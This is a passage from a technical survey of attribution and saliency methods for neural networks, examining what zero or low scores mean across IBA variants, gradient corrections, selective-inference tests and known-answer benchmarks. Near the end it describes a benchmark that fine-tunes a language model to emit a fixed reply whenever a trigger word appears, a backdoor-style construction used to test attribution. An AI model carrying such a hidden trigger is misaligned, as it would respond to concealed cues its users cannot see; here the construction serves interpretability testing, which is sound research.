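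Khakzar, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining COVID-19 and Thoracic Pathology Model Predictions by Identifying Informative Input Features*, reversed the task with Inverse IBA, which looks for the smallest part of the layer whose removal destroys the prediction. It passes on λε + (1 − λ)R, so a high λ now means deletion, and it maximises the cross-entropy instead of minimising it. In a chest X-ray of an enlarged heart, Inverse IBA highlighted both sides of the heart. In another X-ray, ordinary IBA marked two lung regions that had the highest severity score, while Inverse IBA marked all the regions with that score and one mildly affected region.

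The Inverse IBA objective does not guarantee that the method finds every region that can have predictive information, although Khakzar and colleagues say that it finds them all. For example, let f = x₁ AND x₂, with input (1, 1), and suppose that replacing a feature with noise has the same effect as setting it to 0. Deleting x₁ alone changes the output to 0, so Inverse IBA can give x₂ a score of zero even though the prediction depends on x₂. Ordinary IBA would keep both features.

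A feature can be relevant even if both methods give it a score of zero. For (x₁ AND x₂) OR x₃ at (1, 1, 1), for example, ordinary IBA can keep only x₃, and Inverse IBA can delete only x₁ and x₃. Both maps then give x₂ a score of zero, although x₁ and x₂ together would be enough to make the output 1 if x₃ were missing.

These failures occur because several features can carry the same information, and because some information is available only from a combination of features. *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy*, a 2026 review, contrasts bottleneck methods, which measure how much information flows to an output, with methods that separate information into redundant, unique and synergistic parts. Synergistic information is available only from several sources together.

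### From hidden layers to pixels

IBA's guarantee applies to positions in a hidden layer, but people read the heatmap as a statement about pixels. Each position corresponds to a block of pixels in the heatmap but responds to a larger area of the image, called its receptive field, and neighbouring receptive fields overlap. For the layer chosen in the ResNet-50 experiments, the block is 8 by 8 pixels and the receptive field is a square about 90 pixels wide.

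Consider a row of three pixels and a hidden layer with two activations:

r₁ = x₁ + x₂ and r₂ = x₂ + x₃.

If the output is r₁, it does not depend on r₂, so IBA can give r₂ a score of zero. Enlarging the map may place this zero over part of x₂, which still affects the output through r₁. Blacking out pixels with a score of zero can therefore change the prediction even when the guarantee holds in the hidden layer.

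Moving the bottleneck closer to the image would reduce the overlap, but it makes the information estimate worse. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a picture of a broom. As IBA moved towards the first layer of VGG-16, it overestimated the information by more, so the optimisation added more noise and the broom disappeared from the map. Averaging over channels also assigned information to a nearby rubbish bin.

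Their method, InputIBA, uses a deep layer to guide a mask on the pixels:

1. Run IBA on the deep layer, where the Gaussian approximation is more accurate.
2. Train a generative model to find a pixel mask, λ_G, that makes the deep layer's activations resemble those from step 1.
3. Optimise a final pixel mask, Λ, with λ_G as a guide to which pixels should pass.

This gives a map at the full resolution of the image and also works on networks whose hidden layers have no spatial layout. For example, Zhang and colleagues applied it to a recurrent network that classified film reviews.

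With the guide, however, a zero divergence no longer shows that information was blocked, because InputIBA compares the noisy pixel with a distribution that already depends on λ_G. If λ_G is 1, the two distributions are the same, and the divergence is zero for any Λ below 1, even if the pixel passes almost unchanged. A value of zero in the mask Λ does show that information was blocked, because noise then replaces the pixel completely.

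### Zeros that depend on the layer

The choice of layer matters in transformers too. Jiang, Tang and colleagues used IBA to score the tokens in BERT, a language model (*Inserting Information Bottlenecks for Attribution in Transformers*, 2020). They removed the highest-scoring 11% of tokens and measured how far the probability of the target class fell.

| Data set | IBA | Integrated Gradients | LIME |
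|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 0.229 | 0.090 | 0.038 |
| MNLI, matched (does one sentence follow from another?) | 0.374 | 0.226 | 0.244 |
| MNLI, mismatched (the same task on other kinds of text) | 0.367 | 0.233 | 0.260 |
| AG News (news topics) | 0.029 | 0.036 | 0.033 |
| RTE (a smaller data set of the same kind as MNLI) | 0.059 | 0.043 | 0.014 |

With a bottleneck after layer 9, IBA produced the largest drop on every data set except AG News. On film reviews, Jiang and colleagues found that the scores were most meaningful after layers 1, 8 and 9, and that a very low β gave much the same result as using the activations themselves as the map.

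A token's position in a late layer also doesn't reliably correspond to the original word, because attention moves information between positions. If the network has already copied a word's information elsewhere, noise at the word's own position may do no harm.

In *Comprehensive Information Bottleneck for Unveiling Universal Attribution to Interpret Vision Transformers*, Hong, Kim and colleagues (2025) found similar disagreement in vision transformers, which treat image patches as tokens. For one photograph, the map from an early layer highlighted a barrel, while maps from later layers highlighted different parts of some wheels. Maps from layers further apart were less alike, and no layer consistently gave the best map.

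CoIBA places bottlenecks in several layers and uses the same λ for a patch in all of them. Each bottleneck after the first receives activations that earlier ones have already made noisy. If the prediction holds, a λ of 0 means that the network can do without the activations at that position in all the chosen layers at once. This is a stronger guarantee than a single layer gives, but information that leaves the patch before the first bottleneck can still reach the output.

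Khakzar and colleagues had earlier combined layers in the opposite way. Their Multi-layer IBA turns each layer's map into a yes-or-no mask and keeps only the regions that all the masks include. On chest X-rays, the overlap between its maps and experts' boxes, as a share of their combined area, was 0.189, compared with 0.114 for ordinary IBA. But a region disappears if it scores low in any one layer, even if the network needs it in another, so a region's absence from the sharper map is a weaker guarantee that it is not needed.

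*Extending Information Bottleneck Attribution to Video Sequences* (2025) applied IBA to two networks that detect deepfakes. Neither network's performance dropped significantly, but the maps agreed only moderately with human annotators. The paper also lists the computation required and the reliance on noise as limitations.

### Matching images with text

CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a text, has no fixed set of classes for IBA to preserve. *Visual Explanations of Image-Text Representations via Multi-Modal Information Bottleneck Attribution* (2023) therefore introduced M2IB, which explains the image using the text as the target, and vice versa.

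*Narrowing Information Bottleneck Theory for Multimodal Image-Text Representations Interpretability* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) criticises IBA and M2IB for their randomness, dependence on β and lack of negative scores. It also objects that the scores do not directly show how each feature relates to the target. In its example, M2IB highlights a cat's face when the text is about a dog.

Their alternative multiplies all the hidden features z by the same number λ and shrinks the added noise towards zero. They report average improvements of 9% for images and 58.83% for text, with 63.95% faster processing. Removing the noise makes the maps repeatable but removes the basis for IBA's guarantee. Without noise, halving an activation destroys no information, since a later layer could double it again. As λ goes from 0 to 1, λz follows a straight line from all-zero features to the actual ones, much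 like the path in Integrated Gradients. The method never blocks one region to check that the match survives.

A different problem arises when the text does not describe the image. The bottleneck is still optimized to preserve any statistical connection between them. Huang, Liu and Jiao (2026), in *TIB*, call the results forced explanations. Their method estimates how reliable each image-text pair is. For an unreliable pair, it puts less weight on preserving the match and uses stronger noise, so the map of a completely mismatched pair is nearly blank.

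These low scores do not mean that the image had no effect on CLIP's output. CLIP still computes a similarity between a beach photograph and the words "a red car", and changing the photograph can change that similarity. In TIB, a blank map is better read as a sign that the image and text do not match.

### Training the model to give meaningful scores

All these methods explain an existing model. Another option is to build the restriction into the model during training. *From independent patches to coordinated attention* (2026) does this for vision transformers by limiting the information that attention can pass between patches.

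*Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution* (Kim, Choe and colleagues, 2021) gives the scores themselves a probabilistic meaning. It starts from a problem with class activation mapping (CAM), the predecessor of Grad-CAM. CAM scores each position by the class's value there, before the network averages these values into a logit. A common version sets negative values to zero and divides by the maximum, so values of 4, 1 and −1 become scores of 1, 0.25 and 0. Adding 2 to the values of every class leaves all the probabilities unchanged, but the scores become 1, 0.5 and about 0.17, so the third position no longer scores zero.

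Their model, CALM, treats the location z of the decisive visual cue as an unknown variable. One branch of the network estimates how likely the cue is to be at each location, and another estimates the probability of each class given that location. The score for class y at location z is their product:

s_z = p(y, z | x) = p(y | x, z) · p(z | x).

Suppose three locations have cue probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the probabilities of "dog" given these locations are 0.9, 0.5 and 0. Multiplying each pair gives scores of 0.63, 0.10 and 0, which sum to 0.73, the model's probability for "dog". The zero means that the model assigns no probability to the cue being at the third location and the class being "dog".

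The third location still influenced the prediction despite its zero score. The cue probabilities must sum to 1, so its share of 0.1 lowers those of the other two locations. Without it, their cue probabilities would rise to about 0.78 and 0.22, and the probability of "dog" to 0.81. CALM's locations are also positions in a feature map, so pixels from a zero-scored area can affect the scores elsewhere, as in IBA.

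CALM cannot explain an ordinary classifier without modifying it. Developers have to replace the last layers and train the network with a method that works when the cue's location is unknown, such as expectation-maximisation, which alternates between estimating that location and improving the model. Kim, Choe and colleagues report that CALM located the distinguishing parts of similar bird species better than CAM but had lower classification accuracy. The resulting map explains the new network, which may rely on different regions from the original.

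## Can background scores be removed or tested for?

CALM requires a new network, but most people who read heatmaps want to explain one they already have. They can try to remove the background scores from its heatmap, or test whether noise could have produced a highlighted region.

### Thresholds at every layer

Kim and colleagues designed Rectified Gradient (RectGrad) to stop small background gradients from growing on their way back to the input. It applies a threshold at each layer:

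1. For each unit, multiply its activation a by the gradient R that arrives from the layer above.
2. Find τ, the q-th percentile of these products in the layer.
3. Pass the gradient back only through units where a · R is greater than τ.
4. At the input, multiply each pixel's value by the gradient that reaches it, and set negative results to zero.

Kim and colleagues illustrate RectGrad's rule with an output of a₁ + 10a₂ − 100a₃ + 1000a₄ and activations of (3, 2, 1, 0). Multiplying each activation by its coefficient gives 3, 20, −100 and 0. If only the unit with the largest product passes, the gradient goes back through a₂ alone. The unit a₃ has the largest effect on the output, but RectGrad drops it because it lowers the class's score. Kim and colleagues defend this because a classifier picks the class with the largest logit. They also tried using absolute values below the top layer, but those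 maps often highlighted the background or missed the object's distinguishing features.

A zero can therefore mean that a region counts against the class, as in Grad-CAM, or that its support fell below the percentile. For example, if 100 units contribute 1.00, 1.01 and so on up to 1.99, only the top two pass at q = 98, and they supply less than 3% of the total.

The threshold is a percentile, so the user decides in advance what share of the units to drop, whether or not the network's output depends on them. In photographs of a butterfly, values of q between 80 and 90 kept the butterfly and nearby flowers or grass, while values above 95 kept mainly the spots on its wing. The maps hardly changed for q between 20 and 80, because most activations in a ReLU network are zero and τ therefore stays close to zero in that range. With τ = 0, RectGrad is the same as guided backpropagation times the input.

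In their experiment with a patch of noise in the corner of the training images, Kim and colleagues summed the absolute scores inside the patch. A variant of RectGrad with a different rule for pooling layers gave the lowest total, and the totals for standard RectGrad and DeepLIFT were about as low. The other methods gave higher totals, even after thresholding made their maps similarly sparse. A low score is correct in the statistical sense, but it does not mean that the patch was functionally irrelevant, because the ordinary gradient there was not zero.

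They also replaced between 10% and 90% of the pixels in CIFAR-10 images with a constant, starting with the lowest-scoring ones, and trained new networks on the altered images. Accuracy averaged about 66% with RectGrad's scores, 61% with DeepLIFT's and 56% with random ones. RectGrad was therefore better at finding pixels that a network can learn to do without. But a new network can learn to rely on different pixels, so this does not show that the original network ignored the low-scoring ones.

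### Competition between classes

Gupta and Arora (2019), in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, use the maps for other classes to decide which scores to delete. They had noticed that when a network classified a handwritten 3, the digit's shape was visible in the map for every class. Their method computes gradient times input for every class. It keeps a positive score only if it is the pixel's highest across all classes, keeps a negative score only if it is the lowest, and sets the rest to zero. If a pixel scores 0.5 for "dog", 0.7 for "wolf" and 0.2 for "cat", its score in the "dog" map becomes 0.

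This comparison makes sense only if the scores for different classes share a unit. In a ReLU network without bias terms, multiplying the input by λ multiplies every logit by λ. Differentiating with respect to λ at λ = 1 shows that gradient times input sums exactly to the logit, so each score is a share of its class's logit. The image classifier VGG-19 has bias terms, but Gupta and Arora found that for one photograph the sums still rose roughly in line with the logits.

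In the example, the pixel's score is 0.2 higher for "wolf" than for "dog", which is the reason for deleting its "dog" score. But its score is also 0.3 higher for "dog" than for "cat", which matters if "cat" is the closest rival. Suppose that the logits for dog, wolf and cat are 5.0, 1.0 and 4.9, and that removing the pixel lowers each by the pixel's score. The new logits are 4.5, 0.3 and 4.7, so the network's answer changes to "cat" even though the "dog" map gives the pixel a score of zero.

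Competition can also fail to remove a background score. A pixel that scores 0.50, 0.49 and 0.49 for three classes keeps its full 0.50 in the first class's map, although it raises all three logits almost equally and so barely changes the probabilities.

Gupta and Arora's main evidence comes from sanity checks, which test whether a map changes when the network's weights are randomised. For a photograph of a bird, gradient times input showed the bird's structure no matter which layer of VGG-19 they randomised. The map with competition went almost blank even when they randomised only the final layer.

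In a random network, every class is equally likely to have the top score at a pixel, so Gupta and Arora put the probability that a given class's score is set to zero at 1 − 1/k for k classes. But their rule keeps both the highest positive score and the lowest negative one, so if the scores are independent and equally likely to have either sign, the probability is closer to 1 − 2/k. That is 80% for ten classes and 99.8% for a thousand. The blank map is therefore a result of the number of classes, and is weak evidence that the scores kept in a trained network are the right ones. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) argues that some of the published failures on these checks may be artefacts of the tasks used.

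Competition deletes less in a trained network because the predicted class's scores have to add up to its logit, which is usually much larger than the other logits, often two to four times as large. Gupta and Arora also estimate that if each class concentrates its score on 20% of the pixels, two classes compete for only 4% of them. But this estimate includes only one competing class. An ImageNet classifier has 999 competing classes, and if each concentrated its score on its own random 20% of the pixels, almost every pixel would have at least one competitor.

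### Directions in which the data never vary

Kim and colleagues put the same noise patch in every training image, so the data didn't determine how the output should respond to changes in the patch. Networks that take DNA sequences as input have a similar problem at every position. Their input uses one-hot encoding, which represents each letter by four numbers, one each for A, C, G and T, so that A is (1, 0, 0, 0) and C is (0, 1, 0, 0). The four numbers always sum to 1, so the training data don't determine what the output should be for any other sum.

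Suppose we add c · (x_A + x_C + x_G + x_T − 1) to a network's output. The term in brackets is zero for every DNA sequence, so no prediction changes, but all four gradients at that position rise by c. Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo (2023), in *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics*, remove this arbitrary component by subtracting the mean gradient at each position:

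G′ₐ = Gₐ − (G_A + G_C + G_G + G_T)/4, for each letter a.

This keeps only the part of the gradient that lies in the plane where the four numbers sum to 1. A gradient of (0.9, 1.1, 1.0, 1.0) has a mean of 1.0 and becomes (−0.1, 0.1, 0, 0). If the sequence has an A at this position, its score drops from 0.9 to −0.1. The gradient for C is still 0.2 higher than the gradient for A, so the predicted effect of replacing A with C stays the same.

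Majdandzic and colleagues tested the correction on synthetic sequences of 200 letters. They had inserted known motifs (short patterns that proteins bind to), so they knew which positions should score highly. The correction consistently brought the maps closer to the truth for all four methods they tried: plain gradients, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad and Expected Gradients. At 5% to 15% of positions, the gradient made an angle of more than 60° with the plane, so at least 87% of its length lay in the direction the data leave undetermined. For networks trained on real measurements, where the correct map is unknown, they compared the maps with known motifs by eye and rarely saw a map get worse.

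The correction preserves evidence about the effect of replacing one letter with another, because it leaves the differences between letters unchanged. But a corrected score of zero means only that a letter's gradient equals the average of the four. For example, if the corrected gradient is (0, 3, −3, 0) and the sequence has an A, the A scores zero, even though replacing it with C should raise the output by about 3.

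Majdandzic and colleagues warn that the correction cannot remove other kinds of noise. Some of that noise lies within the plane, because real sequences occupy only its corners, where one number is 1 and the rest are 0. Suppose a network's output includes the term 4 · x_A · x_C for a single position. The term is zero for every real sequence, since no position holds both letters. Yet when the letter is A, the term's gradient is (0, 4, 0, 0), which the correction turns into (−1, 3, −1, −1). This wrongly predicts that replacing A with C would raise the output by 4. In silico mutagenesis, which replaces the letter and runs the network again, correctly gives 0 for this term. It needs no correction because it only uses valid sequences.

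### Sparse surrogates

*ContextCite* (2024) also works by changing the input and running the model again, but it is designed to give most parts of the input a score of exactly zero. It estimates which parts of a context, such as the sentences of a document, a language model relied on for a statement in its answer. *AttriBoT* (2024) sets out the procedure:

1. Remove a random selection of the parts, called sources, and compute the probability p that the model gives to its original response. Repeat this with other random selections.
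2. Convert each probability to ln(p/(1 − p)), which has no upper or lower limit and so suits a linear model better.
3. Fit a linear model, the surrogate, that predicts this number from which sources are present.
4. Use the surrogate's weight for each source as its score.

The zeros come from the fitting method, Lasso, which minimises half the surrogate's mean squared error plus a penalty of λ · Σⱼ|wⱼ|. If each source is absent half of the time and there are enough runs, the penalty moves every weight towards zero by 4λ, and weights smaller than 4λ become exactly zero. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025), which adapts the procedure to single tokens, sets λ to 0.01, so effects of 3, 0.5 and 0.03 would get scores of 2.96, 0.46 and 0.

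Here a zero can mean that the effect is too small to justify the penalty. Fifty sources with an effect of 0.03 each would all score zero, but if their effects add up, removing all fifty would reduce a probability of 80% to 47%.

*Learning to Attribute with Attention* justifies the penalty by noting that a language model often relies on only a few sources for a given passage. If so, the surrogate can work with fewer runs than there are sources. *ContextCite* examined this assumption in 2024 with Llama-3-8B on 1,000 examples from a collection of news articles and 1,000 from a collection of questions. It removed one source at a time and counted it as relevant if the statement's probability changed by a factor of at least 2.

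Such a count misses repeated information, as occlusion does in the OR example. The surrogate handles this case better. Suppose two sentences state the same fact and either is enough to raise ln(p/(1 − p)) by 4. Each then has an average effect of 2, because it matters only in the half of the runs where the other is missing. *AttriBoT* approximates the effect of removing a single source with less computation, for example by running a smaller model, although smaller models gave less faithful scores. Even a perfect approximation would give both sentences a score near zero.

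### Testing a region on the image that suggested it

A significance test of a highlighted region has to account for how the region was chosen. Suppose an image of 100 pixels contains only noise, and a map highlights the ten brightest. On average, they are brighter than the other 90 by about 1.9 standard deviations of the noise. An ordinary test treats the ten pixels as if they had been picked before anyone saw the image. It gives a standard error of 0.33, so the difference looks highly significant even though the image is only noise.

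Selective inference corrects this bias by comparing the result only with cases in which the method would have highlighted the same region. If T is the test statistic and t its observed value, the selective p-value is

p = P(|T| ≥ |t|, given that the method highlights the same region),

computed on the assumption that there is no real difference. Suppose that T would then follow a standard normal distribution, and that t is 2.2. The naive p-value is 0.028. If the network highlights this region only when T is above 1.9, the selective p-value is P(T ≥ 2.2)/P(T > 1.9) = 0.0139/0.0287, or about 0.48. A value that looked unusual is quite ordinary among the cases that lead to this highlight.

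In *Valid P-Value for Deep Learning-Driven Salient Region*, Miwa, Duy and Takeuchi (2023) apply this idea to CAM maps. They treat an image as a fixed signal plus Gaussian noise of known variance, and compare the highlighted region with the same area in a healthy person's brain scan. They then vary T while holding the rest of the information in the two images fixed. Because a ReLU network is piecewise linear, their software can compute exactly which ranges of T lead CAM to highlight the same region.

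For one brain image without a tumour, the naive p-value was 0.03 and the selective p-value was 0.46, so only the naive test would have counted the highlighted region as a discovery at the usual 5% level. On synthetic images of pure noise, the naive test's false positive rate exceeded the intended 5%, while the selective test's did not.

*Statistical Test for Attention Map in Vision Transformer* (Shiraishi, Miwa and colleagues, 2024) extends the approach to attention maps, which show how much weight a transformer gives to each part of an image. Transformers are not piecewise linear, so the method searches for the relevant ranges of T on a fine grid. The table gives the example images from both papers.

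| Test | What it compares | No tumour, naive p | No tumour, selective p | Tumour, selective p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miwa and colleagues, average | mean brightness of the region and of the same area in a healthy scan | 0.00 | 0.78 | 0.0002 |
| Miwa and colleagues, every pixel | each pixel of the region and the same pixel in a healthy scan | 0.03 | 0.46 | 0.0015 |
| Shiraishi and colleagues | mean brightness inside and outside the region | 0.000 | 0.801 | 0.000 |

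The search can be slow. Earlier work searched 20 standard deviations in each direction. A common shortcut adds conditions, such as requiring every ReLU to stay in the same state (on or off), but this makes real differences harder to detect. Shiraishi, Miwa and colleagues (2023), in *Bounded P-values in Parametric Programming-based Selective Inference*, instead calculate how high or low the p-value could still be after each step. In the example with t = 2.2, suppose a search from −3 to 3 finds that the network highlights the region only when T is between 1.9 and 3. Whatever happens outside the searched range, the p-value must lie between 0.46 and 0.51, well above 0.05, so the search can stop.

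### What a small p-value shows

The null hypothesis in these tests is about pixel values, not the network's output, although the network helps determine which region is tested. Rejecting it shows that the region looks different from the rest of the image, or from a healthy scan, but not that the network relied on that region. For example, if the right half of a photograph is much brighter than the left, even a network with random weights could get a very small p-value if its map happened to highlight the right half.

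The reverse error is also possible. Suppose a network recognises a zebra entirely by its stripes, and the stripes average to the same grey as the background. The mean brightness inside and outside the region is then equal, so the null hypothesis is true even though the network depends on the region. Shiraishi and colleagues note that one could replace mean brightness with other image features. A filter that responds to stripes would detect the difference here, but the hypothesis would still be about the image rather than the network.

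A large p-value means only that the data are compatible with no difference, possibly because noise hides a real one, so it does not show that a region is irrelevant in any of the senses above. The tests also start from the regions with high scores, so they cannot confirm that a region with a score near zero is unnecessary.

Miwa and colleagues describe an earlier approach, by Burns and co-workers in 2020, that comes closer to answering the reader's question. It replaces part of the input with plausible alternatives and tests whether the model's original prediction differs from its predictions with those alternatives. Miwa and colleagues object that an image with n pixels has 2ⁿ possible regions, so a person or an object detector must propose a few to test, and that choosing them from the image reintroduces the selection bias.

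In some sciences, researchers want a test on the input. *Statistical Test for Saliency Maps of Graph Neural Networks via Selective Inference* (Nishino, Shiraishi and colleagues, 2025) applies one to EEG recordings, which measure voltages across the scalp. Each recording is turned into a graph whose nodes each represent one sensor during one stretch of time, and whose edges connect neighbouring sensors and successive stretches. A graph neural network classifies the stimulus the person received, and CAM scores the nodes. The test compares the mean input value of the nodes that score above an upper threshold with that of the nodes that score below a lower threshold, and leaves out the rest.

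Nishino and colleagues argue that they must choose and test the nodes on the same recording because a map explains the prediction for one input. A small selective p-value is evidence that the voltage differed between the highlighted and the low-scoring parts of the recording. This is useful to a neuroscientist looking for the brain's response to a stimulus. To find out whether the network used those voltages, the neuroscientist would still have to change them and run the network again.

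## Do methods give zero where the correct answer is zero?

We don't know which pixels of a photograph a network ignored, so we can't check whether a map's zeros are correct. Several groups have therefore built tests in which they know in advance that a region is irrelevant, and measured how much of the score a method assigns to it. They cut the region's connections to the output, optimise its pixels to have no effect, write the network by hand, or control the data. These approaches make the region irrelevant in different senses, and a method that passes one test often fails another.

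### Cells cut off from the output

The Grid Pointing Game arranges four photographs of different classes in a 2-by-2 grid and tests a map for one of the classes. The localisation score is

L = (sum of positive scores in that class's cell) / (sum of positive scores in the whole grid).

A perfect map gets 1 and a uniform map gets 0.25. But all four cells can affect the logit, so a positive score outside the target class's cell may be correct. For example, if the grid contains two similar dogs, features of one dog can raise the logit of the other's class.

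*Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022) removed this doubt with a setting called DiFull. Each photograph passes through the convolutional layers separately, and each cell has its own classification head, so the other three cells cannot affect the logit for the top-left photograph. Covering those cells with grey squares would be a weaker guarantee of irrelevance, because the shape and position of a square can influence a network.

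The bottom-right photograph in DiFull belongs to the same class as the top-left one, so a method that marks whatever looks like the class, whether or not the output depends on it, will mark both.

*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023) extended the test from two ImageNet networks to seven, all convolutional, with 2,000 maps per method. Gradients, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation and LRP were nearly perfect. The gradient methods do well by construction, because the gradient in a disconnected cell is exactly zero. Occlusion also did well, because covering a disconnected cell cannot change the output.

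Grad-CAM failed because of the twin. Suppose a feature map is 4 in the two cells that show the class and 0 in the others, and the logit's gradient is 1 in the top-left cell and 0 elsewhere. The average gradient is 1/4, so Grad-CAM gives both cells a score of 1, and L is 0.5. Grad-CAM++, Ablation-CAM and Score-CAM, which also use one weight per feature map, had the same problem. Layer-CAM, which weights each position separately, avoided it.

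RISE did poorly on every network. Its maps found the right cell in about half of the images and were noisy in the rest. Rao and colleagues blame the random masks, because a pixel outside the cell gets the same credit as the pixels it appears with. The offset in uncorrected RISE scores would also lower L. If pixels in the right cell score 0.8 and irrelevant pixels score 0.4, as in the earlier example, L is 0.8/(0.8 + 3 · 0.4) = 0.4. With enough masks, subtracting the average output would raise L to 1.

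LRP's good result depends on how the network is written. Rao and colleagues added a layer with two extra units that collect the activations of the disconnected cells, one with a plus sign and one with a minus sign. The two cancel, so the network still computes the same function. But the z⁺-rule, a version of LRP that passes relevance back only through positive contributions, now sends nearly all the relevance to the disconnected cells. If the connected cell contributes 2 and the extra units contribute 8 and −8, the output is 2, and the rule gives 80% of the relevance to cells that cannot affect the output. With LRP's basic rule, the relevance of the two extra units would cancel on the way back.

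Rao and colleagues describe DiFull as a coarse sanity check that a good method must pass. They say passing doesn't prove that a method is good, because DiFull doesn't test whether the scores inside the connected cell are correct. The measure also counts only positive scores, so a method could give a disconnected cell a large negative score and still get 1.

A method can also pass DiFull and still produce a map that is hard to use. In the ordinary Grid Pointing Game, where all cells are connected, the gradient methods' pixel maps put positive scores outside the right cell almost as often as inside it. Blurring these maps helped considerably, and on VGG networks, blurred pixel-level Integrated Gradients located the right cell better than Grad-CAM did at the last layer. But blurring also spreads scores across cell borders, so some disconnected pixels no longer score zero, and the DiFull results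 fell slightly.

### Patches optimised to have no effect

Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues (2022), in *Do Explanations Explain?*, left a trained ImageNet network intact and designed the input instead. They start with an image of random noise and add two patches. They optimise patch A to activate one class and patch N to activate another. Let f be the output for A's class. The optimisation of N also penalises

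[f(A, N) − f(A)]² + [f(N) − f(noise alone)]².

If both terms reach zero, adding N doesn't change f, whether or not A is present, so N is a null player in a two-player game. Khakzar and colleagues generated 1,000 such images and measured how much of each map for A's class fell on N.

Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the smallest region that preserves the prediction, had the lowest value, 0.05. Grad-CAM had 0.14, IBA 0.21, Integrated Gradients 0.53 and the plain gradient 0.84. The worst were FullGrad (1.00), which combines gradients and biases from all layers, and DeepSHAP (1.03), which approximates Shapley values with a backward pass.

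These values are safer to use as a ranking than as percentages. Khakzar and colleagues describe the measure as N's share of the total score, but their printed formula has the relevant patch in the numerator, and the reported 1.03 is too high for a share of non-negative scores. A ratio of N's score to A's would fit the results, where 1 means both patches scored the same. The paper gives no chance level.

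Khakzar and colleagues say their framework guarantees that N does not contribute, but this is true at best of the patch as a whole. Suppose N has two pixels, p and q, which add p − q to the output, and the patch changes both from 0 to 1. The patch adds nothing, but changing either pixel alone would change the output. The gradient, (1, −1), describes this correctly. Integrated Gradients also gives 1 and −1, which sum to the correct total of zero, but a measure that takes absolute values or counts only positive scores would count this as a failure. The high values for gradient methods may therefore partly reflect correct descriptions of single pixels.

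The low value for Extremal Perturbation is also weak evidence that it ignores irrelevant patches. In another test, each image contained only one patch, which activated one class and had no effect on the output for a second class. For each class, Khakzar and colleagues computed the patch's average score relative to its surroundings, and then they correlated the two classes' scores across images. A method that ignores the patch when explaining the second class should have a low correlation. The correlation was 0.05 for Grad-CAM, 0.30 for IBA, and 0.76 for both Extremal Perturbation and Integrated Gradients. Extremal Perturbation favors the relevant patch when there are two, but it tends to highlight an irrelevant patch when that is the only one in the image.

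The choice of layer also mattered. When Khakzar and colleagues moved Grad-CAM++ from the last block of a ResNet to the first, its value in the two-patch test rose from 0.45 to 0.83, and IBA's rose from 0.21 to 0.32.

### Networks written by hand

In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) set the weights of small networks themselves, so they knew exactly what each network computes. They compare this to unit tests in software, each of which checks one behaviour.

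In one of these networks, some inputs add the same amount to the logit of every class. For example, suppose two classes have logits 2x₁ + x₃ and x₂ + x₃. Raising x₃ by 1 raises both logits by 1 and leaves the probabilities unchanged. So x₃ is functionally irrelevant to the probabilities but not to the logits, and a map should give x₃ a score of zero only if the map explains a probability.

Lee and colleagues tested seven methods on networks of this kind with ten inputs. Their measure, Mask Error, penalises scores on the shared inputs, and 0 is perfect. Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, two versions of LIME and two approximations of Shapley values all had an error of 0.000. DeepLIFT's error averaged 62.9 and varied very widely between runs.

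The fault was in Captum, a popular software library of attribution methods. DeepLIFT's inventors recommend a normalisation step for maps that explain logits, but Captum applied the step to maps of probabilities and left it out for logits. When Lee and colleagues explained the logits, the error was 0.991 without the step and 0.000 with it. A user who didn't know the correct answer might have mistaken Captum's scores for a property of the network.

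The known answer in a hand-built network can still depend on a reference input. Lee and colleagues define a feature's correct score as the change in output when the feature is set to 0. They also built a network in which a value of 0 is itself important, and they compare it to a medical model in which a heart rate of 0 means the heart has stopped. They write that a method should ideally give such a feature a non-zero score. Yet its correct score is 0 by their printed definition, because setting it to 0 changes nothing. Integrated Gradients gets a perfect result on this test even though it gives the feature a false zero, just as it does for the black cat with a black reference.

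*XAI-Units* also includes a language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which Lee and colleagues fine-tuned to reply with one fixed token whenever the prompt contains a trigger word. If the training worked perfectly, the rest of the prompt would be irrelevant to the probability of that reply. They trained an ordinary version and one that responds to the trigger more reliably but does worse on other tasks, and measured the trigger word's share of the attribution scores.

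In the reliable version, feature ablation, which is occlusion applied to one token at a time, gave the trigger word all of the score. Shapley sampling gave it 67%, LIME 37%, KernelSHAP (another approximation of Shapley values) 14% and Integrated Gradients 4%. Lee and colleagues suggest that Integrated Gradients did badly because the points on its straight-line path lie between tokens and don't correspond to real text. Shapley sampling may have given the trigger word a lower share because it also compares prompts without that word, where the other words may still affect how likely the fixed reply is.

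The methods ranked in the same order on the ordinary version, but none gave the trigger word more than 8%. Since the two versions differ only in their training, much of that shortfall is probably because the ordinary model had not learned to ignore the other words.

### Backgrounds and distractors unrelated to the class

Even when a dataset is built so that a region is statistically uninformative, a network may still respond to that region. For another part of *XAI-Units*, Lee and colleagues pasted geometric shapes or dinosaurs onto textured backgrounds and trained networks to recognise the pasted object. In the balanced data, every object appears equally often on every background, so the background carries no information about the class.

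They trained a convolutional network with about 1 million parameters and a vision transformer with about 2 million, each from five random starting points. DeepLIFT, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients put 94% to 96% of the score on the object for the convolutional network, but only 68% to 71% for the transformer.

The methods were the same, so the difference comes from the networks. Lee and colleagues suggest that the transformer attends to distant patches more freely, while a convolutional network builds its answer from neighbouring pixels. If the transformer's output does depend on the background, a non-zero score there is correct in the functional sense. The transformer's test accuracy was only 82%, so the background may well have interfered with its decisions.

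When Lee and colleagues paired certain objects with certain backgrounds more often, the object's share fell to 50–53% for the convolutional network and 49–58% for the transformer. The maps therefore reflected whether the background had become a useful clue.

Wilming and colleagues built a benchmark around suppressors. Their images have 8 by 8 pixels and are the sum of three parts:

- a signal in the upper left and lower left corners, whose sign depends on the class
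- a distractor in the upper left and upper right corners, whose strength is random
- correlated noise over the whole image

The upper right corner is the suppressor, because a linear classifier can use it to subtract the distractor from the upper left corner.

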